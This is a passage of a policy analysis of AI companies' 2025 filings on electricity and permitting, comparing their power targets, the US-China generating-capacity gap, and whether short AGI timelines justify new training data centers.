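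The formula doesn't give a date for AGI, because calculating one would require knowing which level of intelligence counts as AGI, the value of k and how quickly resources will grow. It doesn't give a number of gigawatts either, because resources include chips and data as well as electricity, and chips become more efficient.

Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token (a short piece of text) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold annual decline, the price would have fallen only about twentyfold in those 16 months.

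Falling costs raise electricity demand only if use grows faster than the energy per use shrinks. Messages that double every eight months grow 2.8-fold a year. If each message needed a tenth of the previous year's computing, OpenAI's total would fall by about 70 percent a year, even with all those new users. The total has been rising because people move on to newer models and because those models do more computing for each answer. So OpenAI's need for power depends on customers continuing to want better models, and growth in their number would not be enough on its own. (Price is an imperfect stand-in for energy, since competition and profit margins affect it too.)

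On speed, Lehane said that computers once took 20 years to beat humans at a newly introduced benchmark, then five, and now take one or two. He saw no reason for this to stop soon. Of the three principles, this comes closest to an AGI timeline, but Lehane didn't extrapolate from it to a date. Doing so could only give a year when models beat new tests as soon as researchers write them. How quickly models beat a test depends partly on how hard researchers made it, and a model can beat people at many tests without matching them at most intellectual work.

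### Zones, highways and waivers

Most of OpenAI's requests would make as much sense to an official who had never heard of AGI. Its longest-running proposal was for AI Economic Zones, which appeared in five of the seven documents. Under OpenAI's 2024 blueprint, state and federal governments would create the zones together, and states would get incentives to approve AI infrastructure faster, including solar farms, wind farms and the restart of idle nuclear reactors. States that subsidized a project could require the developer to share some of its computing power with public universities.

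OpenAI listed wind farms among the energy sources it wanted in November, January and March, but did not mention them from May onward. It gave no reason, though the new administration's opposition to wind power is an obvious possible explanation.

In March, Lehane proposed that the zones include categorical exclusions from NEPA, "such as a national security waiver". This conflated two different things. An agency grants a categorical exclusion because a type of project normally has no significant effect on the environment. A national security waiver would let a project skip the review even if it might do serious damage, on the grounds that competition with China made it urgent. By October, Lehane had separated the two, asking for exclusions for construction without significant effects, and for sped-up or "alternative arrangements" that took account of national security. OpenAI also endorsed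 the SPEED Act, a bipartisan House bill to shorten environmental reviews.

OpenAI also proposed a more ambitious National Transmission Highway Act, modeled on the 1956 law that created the interstate highways. It wanted Congress to provide money and legal authority for power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines. The aim was to make it easier to plan lines, get permits for them and decide which customers pay. Deciding who pays is often the hardest, because a line across several states may benefit some of them much more than others.

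By October, OpenAI's requests no longer included the act. Lehane now asked agencies to use powers they already had. For example, the Energy Department could designate national corridors for important lines, and FERC could write rules for sharing the cost of lines between regions. He still wanted Congress to expand FERC's "backstop" authority, which in some circumstances lets it approve a line that a state has held up. He also asked for quicker permits under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, including through uniform rules for data centers' backup generators.

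Park was more specific about sites when he wrote to the Energy Department, which was considering leasing out its land. OpenAI wanted at least 300 buildable acres, stable ground, industrial quantities of water for cooling, good roads or rail, and a local supply of skilled workers. He asked for "shot clocks", or fixed time limits for official decisions, and for programmatic reviews like those Anthropic proposed in July. He didn't commit OpenAI to bidding, which would depend on whether federal land offered faster access to permits for large power plants, and to scarce equipment or a grid connection.

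OpenAI proposed that data centers get faster grid connections if they can cut their power use when demand peaks. Utilities build their grids for those few hours a year and have spare capacity the rest of the time. If a data center agrees to use less power during the peaks, a utility can connect it without first building plants and lines to cover them. In September, OpenAI committed to working with power companies on this, and said it was already using and designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. It asked regulators to speed up connections for data centers that could reduce their load within minutes. In October, Lehane took the request to the federal level, asking that FERC speed up connections for large loads able to cut back. He pointed to Texas, where he said the grid operator lets projects connect before it has finished upgrading the network.

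This may be OpenAI's best idea for 2030, since it needs little new construction. How much a data center can cut its power use depends on what it is doing. A developer can pause a training run and resume it later, but someone who has asked ChatGPT a question is waiting for the answer. Lehane says more of the progress in AI now comes from computing at the inference stage, which could make OpenAI's demand harder to interrupt. The proposal also weakens the case for the 100 GW target, because the country needs fewer new power plants if flexible data centers can run on spare capacity.

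OpenAI also asked for financial help, including guarantees and tax credits, and for priority access to equipment such as gas turbines under the Defense Production Act.

### Is the electron gap real?

Lehane told OSTP that China added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024, while the United States added just 51 GW. Both numbers are about right. Utility Dive (2025) reported that the United States added 48.6 GW, citing the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency.

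Lehane made a small error with the percentages. He wrote that China's 429 GW was more than half of global electricity growth and that the American 51 GW was 12 percent. If 51 GW were 12 percent of global growth, the whole world would have added 425 GW, less than China added alone. The 51 GW is 12 percent of China's figure. A month earlier, OpenAI had correctly presented 12 percent as a share of global growth, so the number was probably applied to the wrong total.

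According to EcoWatch, the American figure includes 10.3 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. China counts most of its storage separately. Without batteries, the United States added about 38 GW, so China added eleven times as much instead of eight. But China's total includes rooftop solar, while EIA's American total covers only utility-scale plants and is therefore somewhat too low for this comparison. *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2024* (Lyu, Xie and colleagues) puts large solar farms at 57 percent of China's new panels, which leaves about 118 GW of smaller systems.

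Most of China's new capacity was solar. EIA's *China Country Analysis Brief* (2025) reports that China added 277 GW of solar, 79 GW of wind and 54 GW of fossil fuel plants, nearly all of them coal. Official figures in Xinhua's *Renewable energy accounts for 56 pct of China's total installed capacity* (2025) show almost 14 GW of new hydropower and put the wind additions closer to 80 GW. Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024* reports that nuclear capacity grew 6.9 percent to nearly 61 GW, which is an increase of about 4 GW. These additions sum to 429 GW, the total OpenAI used.

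The table below converts these additions into yearly energy using each source's capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant actually produces. The American factors are EIA's for 2025, as given in North American Clean Energy's *During the Past Year, Renewables & Battery Storage Added 61.3-GW* (2026). The Chinese factors are estimates, calculated by dividing each source's 2023 output, mostly from EIA's brief, by its installed capacity at the time. Because solar capacity was growing very fast, its estimate uses the average of capacity at the start and end of the year.

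| Source | China, GW added | Capacity factor | TWh a year | US, GW added | Capacity factor | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 12% | 291 | 30 | 24% | 63 |
| Wind | 80 | 25% | 175 | 5 | 34% | 15 |
| Hydropower | 14 | 34% | 42 | – | – | – |
| Nuclear | 4 | 90% | 32 | – | – | – |
| Fossil fuels (US: all other plants, treated as gas) | 54 | 52% | 246 | 3 | 58% | 16 |
| Batteries | Counted separately | – | – | 10 | – | 0 |
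| Total | 429 | | 786 | 49 | | 95 |

China's new plants can therefore produce about 690 terawatt-hours a year more than America's, equivalent to 79 GW running around the clock. That is only about a fifth of the 378 GW gap in capacity. But China added about eight times as much as the United States in both capacity and energy, because American developers were also building mostly solar. Solar panels do inflate China's total in gigawatts, as critics commonly object, but China is still ahead when the comparison is in energy.

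The capacity factor for Chinese solar is the least certain number here. If Chinese panels produced as much per unit of capacity as American ones, China's total would be about 1,080 terawatt-hours and its lead would be larger. But according to commentary in The Daily Star, China had about three times America's installed capacity in 2024 and generated only a little over twice as much electricity, which supports the lower factor.

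China also has a much bigger power system to maintain. It generated 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, and its new plants could supply about 8 percent of that. REGlobal reports that gas supplied 1,865 terawatt-hours in the United States, or 43 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 4,300. New US plants could supply 2.2 percent of that. Relative to the size of its system, China was building 3.6 times as fast as the United States.

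Not all of the new capacity added to supply, either. Enerdata's figures imply that Chinese generation rose by about 410 terawatt-hours in 2024, well below what the new plants could produce in a full year, partly because many of them opened during the year. New solar and wind farms also let coal plants run less, which reduces pollution and fuel costs but doesn't give AI any more electricity.

OpenAI's most striking example was nuclear power, with 33 reactors under construction in China and none in the United States. Nuclear accounted for less than 1 percent of the capacity China added in 2024. The EIA counted 28 reactors, totaling 30 GW and due by 2029. If they open on time, they could supply more than 230 terawatt-hours a year, and unlike solar panels, they can generate power at night.

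The gap has since grown. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, and the United States added 53 GW. The Chinese total included 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and about 93 GW of coal and gas, according to Courthouse News.

### How much of the gap concerns AI?

Very little of China's new electricity is for AI. Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* cites a forecast by the consultancy Rystad Energy that Chinese data centers of all kinds will reach 60 GW by 2030, nearly double their present capacity, and use 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. Even running constantly at full power, the roughly 7 GW of data centers added each year would use only about 8 percent of the electricity produced by the generating capacity China adds in a year like 2024. The rest goes to factories, homes and vehicles, or replaces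 coal.

China also gets less computing from each unit of electricity, because American export controls keep it from buying the best chips. Huawei's systems use more than twice as much energy as Nvidia's for the same amount of computing, according to estimates reported by ruima, a newsletter about Chinese technology. In one simplified comparison, Chinese companies paid about 40 percent more for the electricity used in each calculation, despite cheaper power. If that is typical, China uses much of its advantage in electricity to make up for its worse chips.

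China's spare generating capacity is a better reason to worry about the gap. David Fishman, an analyst of China's power sector, told Fortune (2025) that China has always kept a reserve margin of at least 80 to 100 percent, meaning about twice the capacity it needs. American regional grids typically have about 15 percent. If the Chinese figure counts solar panels at their full rating, the margin would be smaller on a winter evening. Still, a country with that much to spare can connect a large data center wherever it has the chips to fill one, while an American utility may have to build more capacity first. Fishman said that China sees data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply".

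That shortage would exist even if China had added nothing, so OpenAI could have made its case without mentioning China. Lehane estimated 50 GW for American AI by 2030, and EPRI and Epoch AI put the figure at roughly 5 GW in 2025. Demand would therefore have to grow by 9 GW a year, or about 63 terawatt-hours at an average load of 80 percent. The plants that opened in the United States in 2024 can produce 95 terawatt-hours a year. AI alone would take two-thirds of that, before anyone replaced an old power station or connected a new factory.

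### What 100 gigawatts a year would mean

Lehane wrote that 100 GW a year would cover ordinary growth in demand, replace retiring plants and "fuel American AI dominance". He didn't show how he reached the number, how much of it was for AI or when construction could stop. OpenAI's own plans were much smaller. Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and other partners, had nearly 7 GW planned at six American sites, and the company expected to secure its full commitment of 10 GW, a tenth of one year's target, by the end of 2025.

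He also presented the target as a way to close the electron gap, but an American total of 100 GW would still be 329 GW short of China's 429 GW.

The bigger difficulty is that Lehane did not specify a type of power plant or say whether batteries would count. At the capacity factors above, 100 GW of nuclear reactors would produce about 800 terawatt-hours a year, and 100 GW of solar panels about 210. American developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, of which 51 percent is solar, 28 percent batteries and 14 percent wind, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). McCarthy (2026) found that these three made up 90 percent of the capacity the country built in the first half of the year. With the 2026 mix, 100 GW would produce about 185 terawatt-hours a year. AI's 63 terawatt-hours would be about a third of that, and plant closures would offset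 some of the rest.

With batteries included, the target is also less ambitious than it sounded in October 2025, when it was about double what the United States was building. Energy Connects reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States. That implies the United States would add more than 110 GW a year in the firm's base case, although BloombergNEF may count capacity differently from EIA.

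## Did Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon argue from AGI timelines too?

Google did not argue from AGI timelines, and published accounts of the other three companies' comments give no sign that they did. All four asked OSTP for faster permits, citing growing use of AI, the economy and competition with other countries.

### Google's two paragraphs on energy

Google told OSTP in March 2025 that a potential lack of new energy supply was "the core constraint to expanding AI infrastructure in the near term". It wrote that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months, and that inference would grow by orders of magnitude. It said better efficiency would offset some of this, but widespread adoption could raise electricity use sharply.

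Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured. Google therefore started from much the same trend as Anthropic, but used it only to argue that demand would rise and did not say how capable the resulting models would be.

Google's comment gives one power figure, a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 GW more in 2026 than in 2024. Google took it from the SemiAnalysis article that Anthropic would cite in July for its 2028 numbers. In that 2028 forecast, the United States accounted for 70 percent of the world total. If the same share applied to the earlier growth, American AI would need about 28 GW more over two years, or 14 GW a year. Anthropic's March target of 50 additional gigawatts by the end of 2027 works out to about 18 GW a year. Google therefore cited a pace more than three-quarters as fast as Anthropic's without forecasting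 AGI, though unlike Anthropic it did not propose the number as a national target.

Google asked for reforms to permitting and transmission, along with federal and state "tools for de-risking investments" in advanced power generation and grid technology. It also wanted better planning of the electricity system, closer links between regional grids, training for the building trades, and incentives for utilities to get more out of their existing equipment. Google made these requests in two paragraphs of a 12-page document, without naming a law to change or setting a deadline.

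AGI comes up seven pages later, in a passage about technical standards. Google wrote that new federal efforts on American leadership and national security were needed because of rapid advances, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence". It wanted officials to identify dangerous capabilities and develop ways to test for them. Google gave no date for AGI and did not connect it with electricity.

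### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft told OSTP that the United States must stay at the forefront of AI, according to PYMNTS, and pointed to the more than $50 billion it was investing in American AI infrastructure in 2025. It asked for a modernized grid, permits for data centers, and more American manufacturing of critical grid components.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave fuller reasons when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. In written testimony quoted in Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025), he said that 50-year-old infrastructure could not meet demand from "AI, reshoring of manufacturing, and increased electrification". Reshoring and electrification would add to demand even without AI. The published version, Microsoft's *Winning the AI race*, describes the contest with other countries as "both a sprint and a marathon".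 Smith argued that winning would take massive data centers with federal support, as well as widespread use of the technology.

Smith's most specific complaint was about the federal wetlands permit issued by the Army Corps of Engineers, which he told the senators was the biggest permitting problem in the country. According to S&P Global, he said the permit took up to two years, while a company could get state and local permits in under one. Anthropic later stressed local zoning instead. Smith's account may be the better guide to data centers because Microsoft files many applications of its own, although the company isn't neutral. He also suggested that Congress might designate a lead agency to speed up applications, according to E&E News' *Big tech warns electricity, NEPA bottlenecks threaten AI build-out*.

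Meta made two energy and permitting requests on page 11 of its comment, according to *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Dinesh's Georgetown University student paper on corporate influence. One was for a "Nationwide Permit for Data Center Uses", which would approve a whole class of projects in advance so that each developer doesn't need an individual permit. The other was for a quicker process under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers construction that fills in wetlands. Anthropic also asked for a nationwide wetlands permit in July, four months after Meta.

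Meta's comment treated electricity as a side issue. Platformer reported that most of the comment argued for "open source" AI, meaning models that anyone can download. Meta called such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It was arguing against restrictions on these models, and may have given a different reason for wanting faster permits.

Amazon wanted simpler rules for nuclear projects and transmission upgrades, and PYMNTS says it argued that the country needed them to stay competitive. New reactors make more sense for a company that expects to need more electricity for decades than for one trying to meet a 2027 deadline. When Amazon later welcomed the AI Action Plan, it wrote that the United States had to prioritize energy for data centers "to maintain global leadership in AI". It also credited its data center investments with an average of 37,000 jobs a year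 since 2011.

It is unclear whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent a comment. It is not among the seven companies whose comments Dinesh compared, or the 16 large technology companies whose comments Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read closely for *The People Have Spoken*. Neither list covers every company that replied.

### The companies side by side

| Company and document | AGI or an equivalent | Date for it | Power figure | Main reason for urgency |
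|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | 50 GW more for US AI by 2027 | Powerful AI is close, and developers may go abroad |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | AGI, which the sector "approaches" | None | None | China's goal of leading by 2030 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Mission statement only | None | 100 GW a year for all US users | China's new power plants and its 2030 goal |
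| Google, March 2025 | AGI, once, outside the energy part | None | Nearly 40 GW more for AI worldwide, 2024 to 2026 (a quoted forecast) | Growing use of AI and global competition |
| Microsoft, March comment and May testimony | None reported | None reported | None reported | Staying ahead in AI; demand from AI, factories and electrification |
| Meta, March 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Winning the AI race against China |
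| Amazon, March 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Keeping the United States competitive |

The last three rows are less certain than the others because they depend on other people's summaries. A summary could easily omit a passing mention of AGI like the one in Google's comment, and PYMNTS left out Meta's permit requests. But PYMNTS also gave Anthropic only a few lines, and still included both the late 2026 forecast and the 50 GW figure. If Microsoft or Amazon had made a similar forecast prominent, PYMNTS would probably have reported it.

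Anthropic is the only company in the table known to have given OSTP a date for human-level AI.

### What the other ten thousand comments were about

Most of the comments were about copyright. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to extract policy recommendations from all of them. Individuals wrote 93 percent of the comments, and about 95 percent of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. IFP attributed 721 comments to organizations and extracted 4,784 recommendations.

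IFP tagged 1,129 of the recommendations as infrastructure, or 24 percent, making it one of the three most popular topics. The share that concerned electricity must be smaller, because IFP's category also includes chip factories, robotics and computing for university researchers. Companies developing frontier models tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement. Industry associations and academics, who were not developing such models, also leaned toward infrastructure, though many of the academics may have wanted computers more than power lines.

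IFP also grouped similar recommendations together. The main groups under infrastructure included leasing federal land for data centers, narrowing the reach of NEPA, reforming interconnection, and using federal authority to build high-voltage lines faster. Another was using the Defense Production Act to speed up permits for AI energy projects. Anthropic's July report contains a version of nearly all of these. (IFP campaigns for faster construction of AI infrastructure itself, so it had a reason to give these ideas prominence.)

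IAPP counted a slightly different number of organizations, about 755, and wrote that they "frequently mentioned" the need to expand infrastructure and the grid, but it did not say how many did. Neither IFP nor IAPP published a count of comments that mentioned AGI, so there is no good estimate of how common that argument was.

Carvão and colleagues came closer to measuring what respondents believed. They had a language model assign each comment a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". In an initial test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the same type of institution about 99 percent of the time and the same worldview about 85 percent of the time. The researchers used Gemini for the full set because it was much cheaper. It discarded 485 comments for lack of policy content. The researchers' example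 of such a comment was "Please bring some data centers to Utah!"

They concluded that frontier labs and internet platforms tended to be accelerationists, who want faster development and less regulation, while older suppliers of business software and equipment more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Technology companies generally lacked interest in safety, though Anthropic was a notable exception. But the six labels don't distinguish companies by when they expect AGI. The model was instructed to choose "national security hawk" for any comment that emphasized American leadership in international competition, so a company expecting AGI in 2027 and one expecting it in 2070 could both get that label.

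Some organizations outside the industry did cite AGI in their arguments. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, listed the unique nature of AGI as one of three reasons the action plan was urgent, then gave its recommendations on energy and computing. But FAI acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how near and how serious the risks were, and it recommended policies that would work in many possible futures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group, wrote that companies might spend more than a trillion dollars over four years on more powerful systems, "possibly" including AGI.

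### Did the requests need a timeline?

Meta could ask for a nationwide wetlands permit without forecasting AGI, so Anthropic did not need its forecast to make the same request. The same goes for permitting and transmission reform, which Google and Amazon requested because they expected more people and businesses to use AI and wanted the country to stay competitive. The overlap is a little less significant than it looks because OSTP's notice had listed data centers and energy among its topics, so any large company that answered was likely to ask for something on the subject.

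These companies had commercial reasons to leave AGI out of their arguments, so the omission doesn't show that they thought it was far away. Dinesh examined the bills that each company lobbied on in 2024 and counted those with AI or a related term in the title. These included all four of Anthropic's bills and all nine of OpenAI's, but only 30 of Microsoft's 126 and 7 of Amazon's 108. Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their money from AI, whereas Microsoft and Amazon also sell many other things, including computing power for other companies' software. Microsoft and Amazon can support their requests by pointing to existing customers, which is easier to defend before a Senate committee than a prediction about AGI.

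Talk of AGI could also have hurt their other requests. Google complained to OSTP that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and it opposed holding developers responsible when customers misuse their models. Predicting that machines would soon match human experts would have encouraged officials to pay more attention to the risks. Meta had even more to lose because it wanted to keep giving away its models, and officials would probably worry more about that if they expected the next one to rival a Nobel laureate in biology. Meta's comment does not use the word "safety", according to Platformer.

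Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more open when he was recruiting. Heatmap quotes him promising that Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after AI that would surpass people, would have "industry-leading levels of compute". The article is about Meta's giant data centers, including Hyperion, for which the local utility had proposed more than 2 GW of new gas plants. Zuckerberg wrote this some months after Meta responded to OSTP, so the company's ambitions may have grown by then. Still, an omission from a government filing is weak evidence of what a company believes.

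A better argument for the importance of timelines is that they affect how much power a company wants and how soon, even if they don't affect the type of measure it requests. Smith's wetlands permit is a good example. A developer that applied in July 2025 and waited two years would get its permit in July 2027 and, with up to two more years for construction, open its data center by mid-2029. That delay would be expensive for Microsoft, but a company that expects powerful AI in 2027 would get its data center two years after the event it was supposed to prepare for. Both companies want a faster permit, but the second has much more reason to ask for emergency powers if it doesn't get one.

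Anthropic asked for emergency powers to be used as a last resort. But IFP found enough support from others for using the Defense Production Act that it listed the idea as a main theme, and OpenAI gave no date for AGI when it argued for using the same law to get equipment.

The sizes of the requests don't follow the timelines closely either. The largest number in the table is the 100 GW a year that Lehane proposed for OpenAI. It isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50 GW because it covers all electricity users, but it shows that a company can ask for a very large amount of power without predicting AGI. At the other extreme, Meta (2026) announced nuclear agreements in January to support up to 6.6 GW by 2035, eight years after Anthropic's date for powerful AI. Some of that power comes from existing plants. The 2035 date is weak evidence of when Meta expects AGI, because Meta was buying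 the power, not asking the government for it, and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

AGI timelines are more clearly connected to how soon companies wanted power. Anthropic forecast the earliest date for human-level AI and set the earliest deadline for new power, 2027. When it left out the forecast in July, it also pushed the deadline later.

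## Do short timelines justify the power requested, and how have the forecasts fared?

Short timelines do not justify most of the power Anthropic requested for training, because data centers that opened in 2028 would be too late to train an AI that arrived in 2026 or 2027. They are a better reason for officials to build power for running such an AI once it exists. By December 2026, AI was closer to Anthropic's description of powerful AI than any data center was to the 5 GW that the company expected one training run to need by 2027.

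No company set out the whole argument in one place. Anthropic's March letter and July report together imply five premises:

1. AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power.
2. Training a frontier model will soon take gigawatts.
3. The training should happen in the United States.
4. Developers need the power by 2027 or 2028.
5. Federal action can deliver it by then.

### What does ten times the power buy?

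Developers broadly agree that more computing produces better models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling up computing "the key to AI progress", and Anthropic wrote that its internal research showed the same pattern. It is less clear how much each extra gigawatt improves models, but OpenAI's logarithmic rule allows a rough estimate.

The largest training runs in 2025 drew about 150 MW. Raising that to 1.5 GW, with the same chips and training time, provides ten times the computing and moves the model up one step. A second step of the same size takes 15 GW. A third takes 150 GW, more than the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

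Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much computing as training its GPT-2, or four tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* describes the difference between the two models as one between "rudimentary text generation" and "sophisticated problem-solving abilities". A tenfold rise in power would produce about a quarter of that difference, or somewhat less, since better training methods also contributed to it.

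Epoch AI measured 2.2-fold annual growth in the power used for the largest training runs. At that rate, power rises tenfold in about three years. Computing has grown four- to fivefold a year, so it would rise 60- to 110-fold in the same time. Better chips and longer runs would therefore multiply computing by about as much as the extra power would.

By the same rule, a 5 GW run would be 0.4 of a step ahead of a 2 GW run, because it uses 2.5 times as much computing. Developers have been gaining that much every seven or eight months, so American companies would lose that much time if they could power only 2 GW runs in 2028, other things being equal. That could still be their entire lead over China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, put American models "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones.

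Gigawatts are also a rough measure of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws a fifth less power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, but has a quarter more computing capacity because its chips do more computation per watt.

### Training at several sites

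Anthropic wanted exceptional sites because companies train their largest models mainly inside single data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* questions whether they have to. It describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run split across 23 data centers in the eastern half of the country, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. Each data center would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

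Every site holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of each batch of training data to calculate an adjustment to the model. The sites then exchange their adjustments, and each applies the same combined adjustment to its copy before starting the next batch.

The design works only if the exchange is fast. Each batch takes about five seconds to process. Signals cross the network in 0.024 seconds, but the model has 72 trillion adjustable numbers to update, so the full exchange takes 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion for the data centers. Companies have already tried this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of one of its Gemini models between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method at two sites 1,000 kilometers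 apart.

Spreading training across several sites lets developers build where power is available, which weakens the case for federal sites with dedicated transmission lines, though it does not reduce the total electricity needed. Still, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find the power. A network has more parts that can fail, is harder to engineer, and requires permits in many places. Sites of 300 megawatts are also large enough to face long waits for a grid connection.

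Final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, according to Ostrovsky. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Anthropic based its estimate of 20 to 25 GW for training on final runs alone, so that figure may have been too low. But developers can probably do much of the other work at ordinary sites.

### Falling costs

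If AI keeps getting cheaper, officials might do better to wait. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 25-fold a year for one mathematics test and threefold for a harder one.

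Energy use probably falls more slowly than cost, but if it fell as fast, work that needed 5 gigawatts one year would need less than 0.4 gigawatts the next.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. AI will soon be able to do what it does today with far less power, which is a good objection to any claim that a particular level of AI requires a particular number of gigawatts.

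But Anthropic's argument was about having the best model at a given time. Rivals can use more efficient methods too, so whoever has more power can still train the better model. Efficiency has not reduced total demand either. Companies got more work out of each chip and still bought many more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

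### Does the power have to be American?

Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States already hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. All the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appeared to have less combined computing power than the New Carlisle data center.

Some of the new construction is going abroad. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that North America's share of the power in newly proposed large sites fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is to use a site in the United Arab Emirates that Epoch AI expects to have computing power equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips by the start of 2028, about a third more than the largest data center in the world had in November 2026. So the move abroad that Anthropic warned about has begun, although OpenAI is building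 much more in the United States.

China is short of chips. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China cannot turn its spare electricity into a lead in AI without better chips, and the United States could stay ahead even if its companies got some of their power in allied countries. Anthropic's paper called for three measures to secure the lead, none of which concerns electricity: stricter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and faster adoption of AI by democracies.

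The best reason to insist on American sites is Anthropic's warning about theft and coercion, which applies strongly to the Gulf states and much less to countries like Canada.

### The timing objection

If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the latest date in the period Anthropic named in its letter, the developer must start the training run by about July 2027 to allow 100 days for training and two or three months for testing. Anthropic estimates that construction takes up to two years, so the site would have needed its permits by July 2025, the month the AI Action Plan came out. If powerful AI arrives in late 2026, the site would have needed them by mid-2024, before Anthropic had made any request.

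Anthropic's schedule in the July report is later still. Training data centers would open in early 2028 and could produce their first models around that autumn. The company had told OSTP that powerful AI would be built by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029, so the new sites would have only a few months to contribute to it.

New sites are therefore most useful for creating powerful AI if it comes later than Anthropic said it might. An official who expected it in 2027 would have had little reason to lease federal land for training it, but an arrival in 2032 would have left plenty of time to benefit. Anthropic could reasonably ask the government to prepare for a later arrival too, but then the case for the power depends on the chance that the early date is wrong.

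Faster construction reduces the problem somewhat. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI follows take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), begin in February 2025, when it had no power. Twenty-one months later it was the largest in the world. Few other developers have built that quickly, but one that did could have obtained a permit at the start of 2026 and trained a model before the end of 2027.

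One reply to the objection is that powerful AI would not be the last model, and a site that opened in 2028 could train its successors. Anthropic's 2026 paper rejects the idea of a finish line. It argues that models will increasingly help to build the next ones, so an advantage in computing becomes an advantage in methods. That is plausible, but under the logarithmic rule each further step still takes ten times the resources of the one before, and someone would have to show that going beyond Nobel level is worth it. AI researchers might also find ways to train their successors with much less power.

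A stronger reply is that AI needs power to run after it is built. Amodei's original definition of powerful AI included millions of copies working at once. Epoch AI's 10 GW design holds 3.7 million chips, or about 2.7 kilowatts per chip including cooling and everything else. If each copy occupied one chip, a million copies would draw 2.7 GW and ten million 27 GW. The figure could be much lower, because one chip can often serve several users, or higher, because a very large model needs several chips. Either way, demand would jump after powerful AI arrived, and power plants opening in 2028 would be in time to meet it.

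Anthropic's contracts fit this explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease obligations before the end of 2030, which leaves about half for later years. A company that wanted computing mainly to create powerful AI by 2027 would not need contracts that run into the 2040s.

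Inference justifies Anthropic's request for more electricity across the country. It is a much weaker reason to build multi-gigawatt training sites on federal land or to use the Defense Production Act to connect them, both of which the company also requested.

A third possible reply is that the country needs the electricity to keep its lead after powerful AI arrives. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that such a lead would last because competitors "can and will replicate" an advanced AI, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The speed at which small open models catch up supports that view.

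Even a short lead can be valuable, however. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025. A Chinese developer with the same head start could have used such a model to look for ways into American systems. If months matter that much, the seven or eight months that separate a 2 GW training run from a 5 GW one matter too.

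### Could federal action deliver it?

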